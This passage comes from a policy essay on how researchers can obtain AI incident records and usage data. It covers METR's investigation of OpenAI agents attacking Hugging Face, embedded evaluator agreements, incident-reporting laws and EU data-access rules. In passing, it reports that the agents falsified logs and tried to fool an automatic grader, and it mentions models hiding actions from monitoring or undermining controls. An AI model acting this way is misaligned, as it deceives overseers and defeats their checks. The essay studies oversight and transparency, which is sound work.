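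Finally, OpenAI could redact any non-public information other than the general scope and terms of the investigation. METR's private report quoted more than 100 excerpts of the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its main conclusions.

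Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong disagreed about how much credit OpenAI deserved. One commenter argued against calling the investigation independent, because OpenAI could redact the report and refuse to invite METR next time. Another noted that OpenAI had twice let the team return for more data. Both points are fair. METR reached its own conclusions, but it needed OpenAI's consent to publish much of the evidence for them. METR also didn't publish the full set of transcripts, so other researchers can't repeat the analysis with a different model or search.

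### Assessors inside the company

METR arrived after the damage. An embedded assessor, meaning an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company by agreement, might see the warning signs sooner. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems deceive their developers, wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

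Anthropic came closest to offering this. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and a place to work. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasizes that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can, however, require them to redact some sensitive information. Its stated reasons for secrecy are that some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

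OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September, but the agreements OpenAI announced in November are more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement under which the nonprofit research lab will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will see selected tests, many transcripts from past training and testing, and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. It can publish a list of what it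 asked for and what OpenAI refused.

The strictest term bars Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models. An internal-only model drove the Hugging Face attack, so the same rule would have prevented METR from publishing most of its findings. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report, and Transluce can complain to the committee about OpenAI's decisions on access and redaction.

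Six Apollo Research staff will work at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so.

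That rule protects OpenAI from having office gossip reported as fact, but it also makes it harder to report things employees know that nobody wrote down, such as whether a team ignored a warning. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

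Under the remaining agreements, METR plans to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest recent training run and test the systems that monitor OpenAI's models. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. It will publish some findings, but Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

Letting a company delay publication can be reasonable, especially if a report would reveal a security flaw before the company has fixed it. In September, OpenAI listed time to fix problems before publication among its principles for outside assessments (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A fixed maximum delay would help, because without one a company could hold back a report until it no longer mattered.

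Even one evaluator's terms have varied a good deal within a year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR non-public information and had no right to approve the final report. But any company could withdraw without METR telling readers, so one with embarrassing results could have left unnoticed. In June, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

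Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't take away, too few staff, and close social ties to people at AI companies, which METR has acknowledged. METR is at least not short of money from elsewhere, having announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But the comparison with banks is weak on the most important point, because a bank cannot remove its supervisor.

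### A conclusion without its evidence

METR's first big report from inside Anthropic shows how much redaction can keep from readers. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too. The report did not concern an incident, but the same kind of agreement could govern a report on one.

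Readers therefore got an important conclusion from a credible source but very little information to check it with. Outsiders could find faulty customer counts in EAGLE-I, Oak Ridge's outage archive, because they had the data. If METR had made a comparable mistake in a redacted passage, only METR and Anthropic could have noticed it.

Access still revealed something that the public could not have learned from Anthropic's publications. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up that AI gave its research at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR found a central estimate of just below two in the private version. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of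 1.97.

The public statement that the figure was less than 2 was literally true, since the private figure was 1.97. But a reader could easily have imagined 1.3, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. To catch this sort of thing and inform the public, an outsider needs to see the private figure and be free to publish it.

NPR reports that the redacted assessment increased concern about how close AI companies are to automating their own research, and that some people called for new regulation. A conclusion can evidently influence a debate even when the evidence for it is withheld, so it is more important that someone other than the evaluator can check that conclusion.

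### Reports that the law requires

Anthropic and OpenAI gave evaluators access voluntarily. Companies have less choice about reporting to governments, but incident reporting laws mostly give the records to officials and cover fewer incidents than their names suggest.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most computationally demanding AI models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law lists four kinds of incident:

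- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

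A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth kind of incident requires no harm, but it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke deception.

It isn't clear that the Hugging Face attack would count. Nobody appears to have been hurt, which seems to rule out the first and third kinds. The fourth might apply, because the agents falsified records and the test was designed to measure hacking rather than to provoke deception. But Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and were mostly trying to fool an automatic grader. A lawyer could argue either side, and the answer would depend on transcripts that OpenAI controls.

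Researchers can't use a public records request to get the reports companies file, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, federal agencies and other state agencies. Starting in 2027, it must also produce a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information that leaves out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

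Yearly totals will probably be even less useful for AI incidents than they are for power outages. SAIFI and SAIDI combine thousands of outages, so they are at least stable measures. Only a few companies build AI models of this size, and critical incidents should be rare. If three occur in a year, an aggregate report can include little detail about any of them without revealing which company was involved.

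New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or having good reason to believe so, a much shorter deadline than California's. Amendments brought most of the act's definitions close to California's. The reports go to the state, where a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee large developers and publish a yearly report. The act does not give researchers a right to read an individual company's report. A request under New York's general freedom-of-information law would probably run into that law's exemption for trade secrets.

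The European Union asks for the most detail. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities "without undue delay". A code of practice from July 2025, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, turns this into deadlines. A company should send its first report within:

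- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to people's health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

It should then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The code calls for a chain of events and an analysis of the cause, including the outputs that led to the harm and the inputs that produced them. This record is detailed and much closer to what METR saw than anything California will publish.

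The code's category for cybersecurity breaches seems to fit the Hugging Face attack better than anything in SB 53. It is less clear how the rules apply to a research prototype that OpenAI never released, although the attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which was a public product. The AI Act requires officials to protect confidential information and trade secrets, and neither the act nor the code gives independent researchers a way to read the reports.

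| Arrangement | First deadline | Who may see the record of a single incident? | What can other researchers see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | The Office of Emergency Services and officials it shares reports with | Anonymized yearly totals, from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | State officials | A yearly report from the new office |
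| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Two to 15 days | The AI Office and national authorities | No regular publication of incident reports |
| METR's Hugging Face investigation | None, because it was voluntary | Three researchers, for six days | A 91-page report with redactions |

A bill in the US Congress would add a federal reporting duty with similar gaps. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23, 2026, naming the attack as an example. The bill would require reports of events such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage, or a model hiding its actions from monitoring, but only if they happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were in a structured test, so the bill might not require a company to report an attack like the one its sponsors cited.

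These laws resemble the rules for telephone outages, which keep reports confidential. California could instead publish the date, type of incident and type of harm for each report and withhold the narrative, following the model of the Department of Energy's DOE-417 reports. With so few companies filing, people might guess who was involved, but the public energy data also includes each utility's name and territory.

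### Proposals for wider access

METR has proposed that AI companies systematically log all incidents of misbehavior and investigate the worst ones in depth, according to The Decoder. Ideally, independent researchers would run or at least review those investigations. Investigators would try to establish what drove the behavior and how training had led to it, questions that were outside METR's own agreement with OpenAI. The plan is voluntary, so each company would still decide which researchers to invite and what they could publish.

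One commenter on LessWrong wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested the law should require companies to submit to investigation once an incident reaches a set level of severity. The board can demand evidence, and it normally opens a public file of factual records from its major investigations. It does not release cockpit recordings, but it publishes the relevant parts of the transcript. A similar agency for AI could publish the parts of an agent's log that explain an incident and keep the rest private. The agency would need staff who understand the systems, and METR's experience suggests it would also need a lot of computing power and a model other than the one under investigation to read the logs.

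Another idea is to license independent verification organizations, private bodies that would check AI companies against a public standard. Under SB 813, a California bill proposed in 2025, developers that passed could gain some protection from lawsuits. These organizations might see incident records regularly, not just after a scandal, but outsiders could see only a certificate. If companies also choose and pay their verifiers, strict ones may lose business to lenient ones. Lawmakers could reduce both problems by requiring verifiers to publish their findings and by having someone other than the company assign the verifiers.

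A gated archive would help more researchers. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests giving investigators fuller logs than those in an initial report, and an archive could extend this access to researchers approved by an independent body. They could work on secure computers and take away only their results. The Hugging Face transcripts would be a good start because they contain no customers' chats. Other teams could check METR's count of falsified logs or repeat the analysis with a different company's model. Dunn and colleagues left open the same choice between public and approved access for outage data in 2019.

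Researchers also need to know more about how companies use AI internally. A rule that applied only to released products would miss the model that did most of the damage in July. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use, but those summaries are also exempt from public records requests. Even a few published figures would be useful, such as how many agents a company runs internally, what share of their activity it monitors, and how many incidents it found. A rise in incidents would be hard to interpret without the share monitored, because it might reflect better detection rather than worse behavior.

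#### Trade secrets and security

Companies have good reason to restrict raw transcripts, because an agent's written reasoning may reveal how its developer trained it, and a large collection could help a competitor train a rival model. These concerns are a much weaker reason to withhold how long an attack lasted, what the agents did to the victim, or when the company noticed. METR published dates, numbers of agents and a long account of their behavior, apparently without revealing what OpenAI most wanted to keep secret.

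Security is the harder objection, because a detailed record of a successful attack can guide the next one, and every additional organization that holds the record is another target. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but it is a well-funded specialist, and a university department might protect its records less well. This favors two measures that don't require keeping records closed permanently: letting researchers study records where they are held instead of sending them copies, and delaying access until companies have fixed the flaws a record describes.

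#### Would companies record less?

A company that expects outsiders to read its logs may keep fewer of them. It may also look less hard for incidents, since SB 53's 15-day reporting period begins only when the developer discovers one. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR worried about discouraging companies from sharing information at all.

Companies have their own reasons to keep logs. OpenAI needed its transcripts to work out what its agents had done, and a company without them would struggle to prevent a repeat. But a company's lawyers may see the same transcripts as evidence that a future plaintiff could use. Aviation law deals with part of this problem by barring the safety board's reports from lawsuits over damages, although the underlying facts can still be presented in court.

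The more direct answer is to require companies to keep records. Oregon requires utilities to record interruptions, so they can't avoid scrutiny by failing to write one down. The EU's code asks companies to keep their documentation of serious incidents for at least five years, and the AI Act sets a minimum of six months for the automatic logs of high-risk systems. A retention rule for AI agents would also need to cover internal tests, and someone would have to check that the logs were complete. One way to check is to compare messages with the agents' transcripts, as METR did for 100 messages, provided that the company hands over both.

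## Legal rights to obtain AI usage data

The European Union comes closest to giving independent researchers a legal right to study how people use an AI system. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and search engines and puts extra duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, placed ChatGPT in that group.

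One of the extra duties, in Article 40 of the act, is to give data to researchers who study "systemic risks" in the EU. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), these risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health, children and mental well-being. Paragraph 12 of the article covers data that anyone can see on the service, and paragraph 4 covers data that only the company can see.

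### Public data

A researcher who wants public data, such as posts on a social network, applies directly to the company. The researcher must be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, keep the data secure and ask only for what the project needs. The company must then provide access without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible. *Article 40 DSA*, guidance from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, confirms that people who don't belong to a research organization can apply.

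A right like this would have helped the people who copied outage maps, which utilities could change or remove at any time.

Companies have not always complied. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million for several breaches of the DSA. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access* explains that, under the decision, X's charges for access unlawfully restricted research, and a company can't reject applicants just because they aren't affiliated with an institution. X had also rejected researchers outside the EU, but paragraph 12 requires only that the research concern risks in the EU. The Commission approved X's plan for complying with the act in July 2026, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

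The Commission looks for signs that a company is systematically breaking the law and does not rule on individual refusals, so a researcher whose complaint contributes to a fine may still never get the data.

Researchers' access to data depends heavily on which company they ask. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a set of notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German social science institute GESIS, reports that companies disagree about which data count as public. In notes on another talk, Bruns reports that X rejected about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three-quarters. Some of the tracking behind such comparisons relies on researchers to report their own results, so the true shares could be different.

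Even an approved researcher may not get everything that users can see. Goanta and Iamnitchi, in *If at first you don't succeed*, call TikTok's interface for researchers "mysteriously incomplete and buggy". Because it did not reliably supply public posts, their team tried to get them through the slower procedure for non-public data. Someone who copies an outage map at least saves what customers saw, but a researcher who uses a company's special interface should compare a sample of the results with the live service to check for missing data.

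### How a request for non-public data works

Chatbot conversations are mostly private, so paragraph 4 matters more for AI. It is open only to vetted researchers, whom a national regulator has approved for a particular project. Coimisiún na Meán lists seven things that applicants must show:

- they belong to a research organization, which can include a civil society group that does scientific research
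- they are independent of commercial interests
- they have disclosed the project's funding
- they can keep the data secure and confidential and protect personal data
- they need the data they are asking for, and for the period they propose
- the research will help people understand systemic risks in the EU and assess what the company does about them
- they will publish the results free of charge

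The rest of the procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) and the act itself:

1. The researcher applies through an online portal. An application covers one service, so a study of three services needs three applications.
2. The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base makes the decision. For most large services this is Ireland. Researchers can instead apply to the regulator in their own country, which gives an initial opinion and passes the application on.
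3. Within 80 working days, the deciding regulator either sends the company a "reasoned request", which is a formal demand for the data, or tells the researcher why it won't. It can take longer if it explains the delay.
4. The company has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously weaken its security or the protection of confidential information such as trade secrets.
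5. The regulator has 15 days to rule on those changes. A company that still objects has five working days to propose mediation, which it must pay for and which the regulator can decline. Either side can also go to court.
6. The company provides the data by the date in the request, along with any documentation needed to understand it.

Mediation must begin within 20 working days of the company's proposal and can last up to 40 more. If every stage takes the full time allowed, the researcher waits 145 working days plus 30 calendar days, or nearly eight months, not counting public holidays, extensions or court cases.

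#### Who decides what the company can withhold

Under paragraph 4, the regulator has the final say on what a company must provide, unless a court overrules it. The European Commission says that commercial considerations are a reason to change how researchers see the data, for example by adding security measures, but not a ground for automatic refusal. METR had a much weaker position when it investigated the Hugging Face attack, because its agreement let OpenAI redact almost any non-public information.

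The regulator also chooses how the company delivers the data, such as by sending files or by letting researchers work in a secure computing environment that the data can't leave. The operator of that environment must give each researcher a separate login, record who accesses what, and supply enough computing power for the project. The company can't forbid standard analysis software or impose its own rules on deleting data unless the regulator's request includes them.

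In principle, this would give vetted researchers more freedom than the three teams in Anthropic's pilot had, because those teams received only descriptions and counts. A vetted researcher with access to the underlying records could notice that a category made no sense and try another, as long as the work stayed within the approved project.

Researchers can ask for any type of data. The regulation's examples include what individual users saw, how a company moderates content, and the results of experiments with new features. Because outsiders may not know what a company records, companies must publish catalogs of their data. Researchers can also request data that the catalogs leave out. Weller considered the catalogs superficial so far, according to Bruns.

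#### Why other researchers can't easily check the results

Vetted researchers can't share the data with journal reviewers or with colleagues who aren't named in the application. They also can't use it for a second project, and Coimisiún na Meán says anyone who joins the team later needs a new application. These rules protect users, but they make mistakes harder to find than in a public archive such as EAGLE-I.

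Another team could apply for the same data and repeat the study. The portal makes this easier by publishing a summary of each reasoned request, including which data the company must provide and how. But the second team would have to pass all seven tests itself, and by then the company might have deleted some of the data.

### No approvals after almost a year

Goanta and Iamnitchi's team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities, applied on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened. They wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams on TikTok had promoted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. Besides public posts, they asked for records of what users had reported, data on sharing outside the app, and TikTok's internal guidelines for moderators.

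The Irish regulator rejected the application in February 2026 because it failed five of the seven tests. The team had not:

- proved that they qualified as vetted researchers
- said enough about their independence from commercial interests
- shown that they could meet the security and confidentiality requirements
- justified the data and the period they had asked for
- explained what they could publish without revealing personal data

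The first failure is the most surprising, because all three researchers worked full time at universities. They had sent documents that weren't in English or Irish, the only languages the Irish regulator accepts, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. They had applied through the Dutch regulator and expected Dutch administrative law to apply, but the Dutch assessment was only an opinion, and the decision fell under Irish law.

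Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They applied before much of the official guidance existed, partly to test the system, and based their security plans on ones that had worked in grant applications. They now think an applicant needs help from the university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start.

Some of these problems should become less common as regulators publish guidance and universities gain experience, but researchers will probably still need institutional support. The hobbyist who recorded outages on an old computer would fail the first test, and a small nonprofit could struggle with the fourth.

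Researchers had submitted 49 applications for data access by May 19, most of them for data from social media companies, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Some concerned AI features. No researcher had obtained access by the spring, according to a Commission official cited in Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). In Germany, applicants had withdrawn six of the first eight requests by the end of 2025, according to PPC Land (2026).

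According to the most recent count, from Weller's talk on September 16, 2026, regulators had not approved any applications more than ten months after the portal opened. They were going through several rounds of questions with researchers before considering approval, so some of the pending applications may yet succeed. Nobody had tested the later stages of the procedure, in which a company asks for changes or goes to court.

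#### Has AlgorithmWatch received Google's data?

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies the effects of automated systems, made the request most relevant to AI. It wants to know whether Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results, are taking readers away from news sites. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* says the group asked how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google and read the summary. It sent the request to the German regulator the week the new rules took effect.

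It is less clear whether AlgorithmWatch's application succeeded. On September 4, 2026, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that AlgorithmWatch was "already using" its vetted access to investigate Google. But Weller said 12 days later that regulators had not approved anyone, and AlgorithmWatch's own account describes only an application. Vermeulen and Lemoine may have meant that the group was using the procedure for requesting access. Google had probably not supplied the data by mid-September.

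The group had tried once before, in February 2024, when it asked for data on how people were using chatbots ahead of that June's European Parliament elections. The detailed rules for paragraph 4 did not take effect until 20 months after that request, when the elections were long over.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

The DSA has no category for chatbots. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine", alongside Google Search and Microsoft's Bing, because it can search the web. The Commission's list gives ChatGPT 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, a figure that comes from OpenAI, compared with 119 million for Bing and 364 million for Google. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the ChatGPT figure counts only people who use its search function, so its total number of users is higher.

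OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to comply with the extra duties, according to PPC Land's report of the Commission's announcement. Vermeulen and Lemoine say the duties start in January 2027, which makes little practical difference. A researcher who applies in the first week of January should get a decision by about the end of April. If OpenAI objects and every later stage takes the maximum time allowed, the data might not arrive until late August.

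#### Do ordinary chats count?

Many ChatGPT conversations involve no web search. If Article 40 covers only the search function, researchers could request data on how ChatGPT chooses news sources, but perhaps not on how it answers someone who is thinking about suicide.

Earlier designations support the narrow reading. As Vermeulen and Lemoine note, the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its private messaging. In January 2026, it likewise based WhatsApp's designation on the 51.7 million users of Channels, a feature for broadcasting to the public. OpenAI could argue that a private chat is more like a WhatsApp message than a Google search.

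The argument for a broader reading starts with the DSA's requirement that companies assess risks from the design of their service and its "related systems". ChatGPT's search answers come from the same model and appear in the same chat window as its other answers, so the chat function may well be a related system. The decision also doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. In its announcement, the Commission described ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that responds to prompts, "including by searching the web".

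The comparison with private messaging is also imperfect, because WhatsApp carries messages between people, while ChatGPT's replies come from OpenAI's own product. If a reply is dangerous, OpenAI's design choices are at least partly responsible, and the DSA's risk assessments are meant to examine such choices. This makes the broad reading more convincing as policy, but the legal basis for the designation was the number of search users. The Commission or a court will probably have to settle the question.

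Outsiders can't correct OpenAI's figures on users in distress without knowing its detector's error rates. A vetted researcher could request the results of OpenAI's tests of the detector, along with weekly counts of flagged users. That request would fit the regulation's examples, which include data on automated moderation systems. It would also be easier to justify than a request for conversations, because it wouldn't involve anyone's private messages. On the narrow reading, however, OpenAI could reply that most of these users were not searching the web.

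#### What Article 40 would still miss

Even the broad reading would leave large gaps. Researchers can't use Article 40 to study Claude, because it is not a designated service. They would also struggle to describe the Hugging Face attack as a risk from ChatGPT, because it happened during an internal test. The incident reporting laws don't give researchers access to such records either.

A company can also object that it no longer has the data. Article 40 lets researchers ask for existing records, but the access procedure doesn't specify how long a company must keep them. If a company deletes chats after 30 days and the regulator takes 80 working days to decide, the chats that prompted the application will usually be gone by the time the company receives the request. A researcher could ask for future data instead, which works for studying common behavior but not a past event. A retention rule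 like Oregon's for outage records would solve this problem.

Paragraph 12 is unlikely to help much in the meantime, because it gives researchers access only to what is public on ChatGPT's interface. Other people normally can't see a user's conversations there.

### A law written for AI

Nicholas argued for researcher access to AI usage data in a 2024 report for the Center for Democracy & Technology. The report covered access to conversations and their metadata, apart from details about the user. A law based on this idea would avoid the dispute over search because it would mainly cover ordinary conversations.

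US lawmakers have mostly focused on social media. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which senators from both parties reintroduced in 2023, would have let the National Science Foundation approve research projects and then required large platforms to supply the data. Congress did not pass it. Its sponsors designed it with social networks in mind, and it would have fit poorly with a chatbot whose users never see each other's messages.

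#### Cost

Individual requests are expensive. Researchers need lawyers and secure computers, companies have to prepare different data for each project, and the Irish regulator has to examine most of the applications in the EU. Anthropic found its own pilot slow and costly even though it chose the partners and didn't need a regulator's approval.

Massachusetts requires every company to report the same 37 fields of outage data each year, which keeps the cost down. An AI law could similarly require a standard set of statistics, such as weekly counts of conversations by subject, refusals and safety flags, along with the error rates of the systems that produced the counts. Researchers would then need individual approval only for questions the statistics couldn't answer. The main risk is that officials would choose poor categories and be slow to change them.

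Applying the duty only to large services, as the DSA does with its threshold of 45 million users, also saves money. But the number of users is only a rough guide to risk, because an AI coding agent with a few million users could do more damage than a search engine with 50 million.

#### Trade secrets

Companies worry that researchers will leak valuable information. When the EU was writing the rules for Article 40, platforms argued that their data were highly sensitive and that researchers might handle them carelessly. Bruns reports that Weller replied in her talk that the same platforms regularly sell such data.

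Her reply is less convincing for AI companies, because their logs could help a competitor train a model, but a secure environment would prevent most copying. The EU has also required disclosure of commercially valuable data. Under the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Google must share anonymized search data with rival search engines and some chatbots.

#### Government access to private chats

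A more serious worry is that a law meant for researchers could help governments read people's conversations. California's detailed outage reports go to the utility regulator's staff, which is fairly harmless because the reports describe power failures. Chatbot logs are more sensitive because people tell chatbots about their health, their politics and sometimes their crimes. A government that held copies of these conversations could use them for purposes unrelated to safety.

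The DSA reduces this risk by keeping the data away from the regulator. Companies give researchers access directly, and Coimisiún na Meán says that neither it nor the Commission holds the data on the researcher's behalf. An AI law could copy this arrangement and also ban the use of the research data in criminal investigations.

Regulators would still have some influence over the research because they decide which projects go ahead. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, an analysis by the Irish law firm Matheson, notes that a researcher can lose access at any time. The European Commission also says that risks to the EU's security could be a reason for extra delay. Such a delay could be reasonable when a project involves sensitive information, but it could also discourage studies that embarrass a government. Courts and published reasons for refusal would provide some protection.

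### Court orders

A lawsuit can force an AI company to hand over real conversations much sooner than Article 40 has. The New York Times and other news organizations sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in federal court in New York. They asked for ChatGPT logs as evidence of how the chatbot used their articles. On November 7, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million logs with identifying details removed. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026.

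That is 80 times as many conversations as Claude analyzed for each team in Anthropic's pilot, and the order covers the text itself. The news organizations originally wanted 120 million logs, and OpenAI offered 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample and provide only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. The court refused, partly because the other conversations could also be relevant to OpenAI's defense that its use of the articles was fair.

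Researchers would have a similar reason to want the whole sample. If they receive only the conversations that match a search, they can count them but can't calculate what share of all conversations they make up, or find the ones the search missed. METR had this second problem with the Hugging Face transcripts, when OpenAI's first selection left gaps.

A court can also stop a company from deleting evidence. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats users had asked it to remove. OpenAI's duty under the order to save new logs ended that September.

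However, the logs can be used only in the lawsuit. A protective order restricts them to people working on the case, such as the news organizations' outside lawyers and technical experts, so the organizations' reporters can't search them for stories. Independent researchers have no right to see them either. Some findings may become public through court filings or a trial, but they will mostly concern copyright. If an expert looking for copied articles found a pattern of dangerous medical advice, the protective order would probably prevent them from publishing that finding.

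## Privacy: why conversations are harder to release than outages

An outage record gives only a place, a time and a number of customers, but even that can point to one home. About 70% of the interruptions in Dunn and colleagues' archive affected a single customer. *Methods for Nine Months of Unplanned PG&E Electricity Outages*, which describes the house-level archive from California, mentions a planned outage whose outline covered six houses, though only one customer lost power. The hobbyist who built the archive left single-customer outages off the map.

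Someone who matched such a record to an address would learn that a household had no power for a few hours. This could occasionally matter, for example if a burglar used live data to find homes where the alarm might be off. But the neighbors could have seen the dark windows, and the record contains nothing about the people inside.

A single message to a chatbot can contain a diagnosis, an employer, a home town and a child's age. It may describe a father's cancer or a colleague's drinking, so it can expose people who have never used the chatbot. Details that are harmless on their own can identify someone when combined, and a distinctive writing style can link an unsigned text to others by the same person.

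Linking a nameless record back to a particular person, called re-identification, is much easier when there are several records from that person. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head*, a legal commentary, describes two cases. In 2006 the internet company AOL released search logs without users' names, and journalists identified individuals by reading their searches in sequence. Researchers also identified people in a set of Netflix film ratings by comparing the dates of those ratings with the dates of public ratings on the website IMDb.

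### Six interviews traced to published work

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which its AI interviewer asked professionals how they used AI. The interviewer also asked the 125 scientists among them to describe a recent research project. Anthropic redacted some details before publishing the interviews.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used widely available AI models with web search to look for those projects. One model picked out 24 interviews that mentioned published work, and another searched for the publications, finding the right one for six interviews. Li confirmed each match by comparing details such as methods, timelines and the makeup of the team. Some of the publications were single-author theses, which identified the interviewee, while a paper with several authors only narrows the search to a small group.

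Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes, so trying all 24 interviews once would cost under $12. Li had similar success by typing requests into consumer chatbots.

The six interviews were 25% of those Li tried to match but only 5% of all 125. Li checked the matches against the publications, not with the interviewees, so a mistake is possible though unlikely. An interview about a research project is also easier to trace than most chats. But the number of matches could grow as more interviewees publish the work they described.

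Being identified could hurt some of these people. A few criticized colleagues or admitted doubts about their own skills, and others described using AI in ways a journal or employer might not allow.

Li told Anthropic within a day of the release and suggested taking the interviews down, at least temporarily, and asking the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to publication and that it had advised them to leave out identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called its redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Anthropic clarified the dataset's description but had taken no further action by January 8, 2026.

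Consent is a reasonable defense, but participants may not have understood the risk. The script for the general workforce interviews included an assurance that answers would not be "personally attributed" to participants. Most chatbot users have not agreed to publication, so a company that released their conversations would have to rely much more on its privacy protections.

### Removing names

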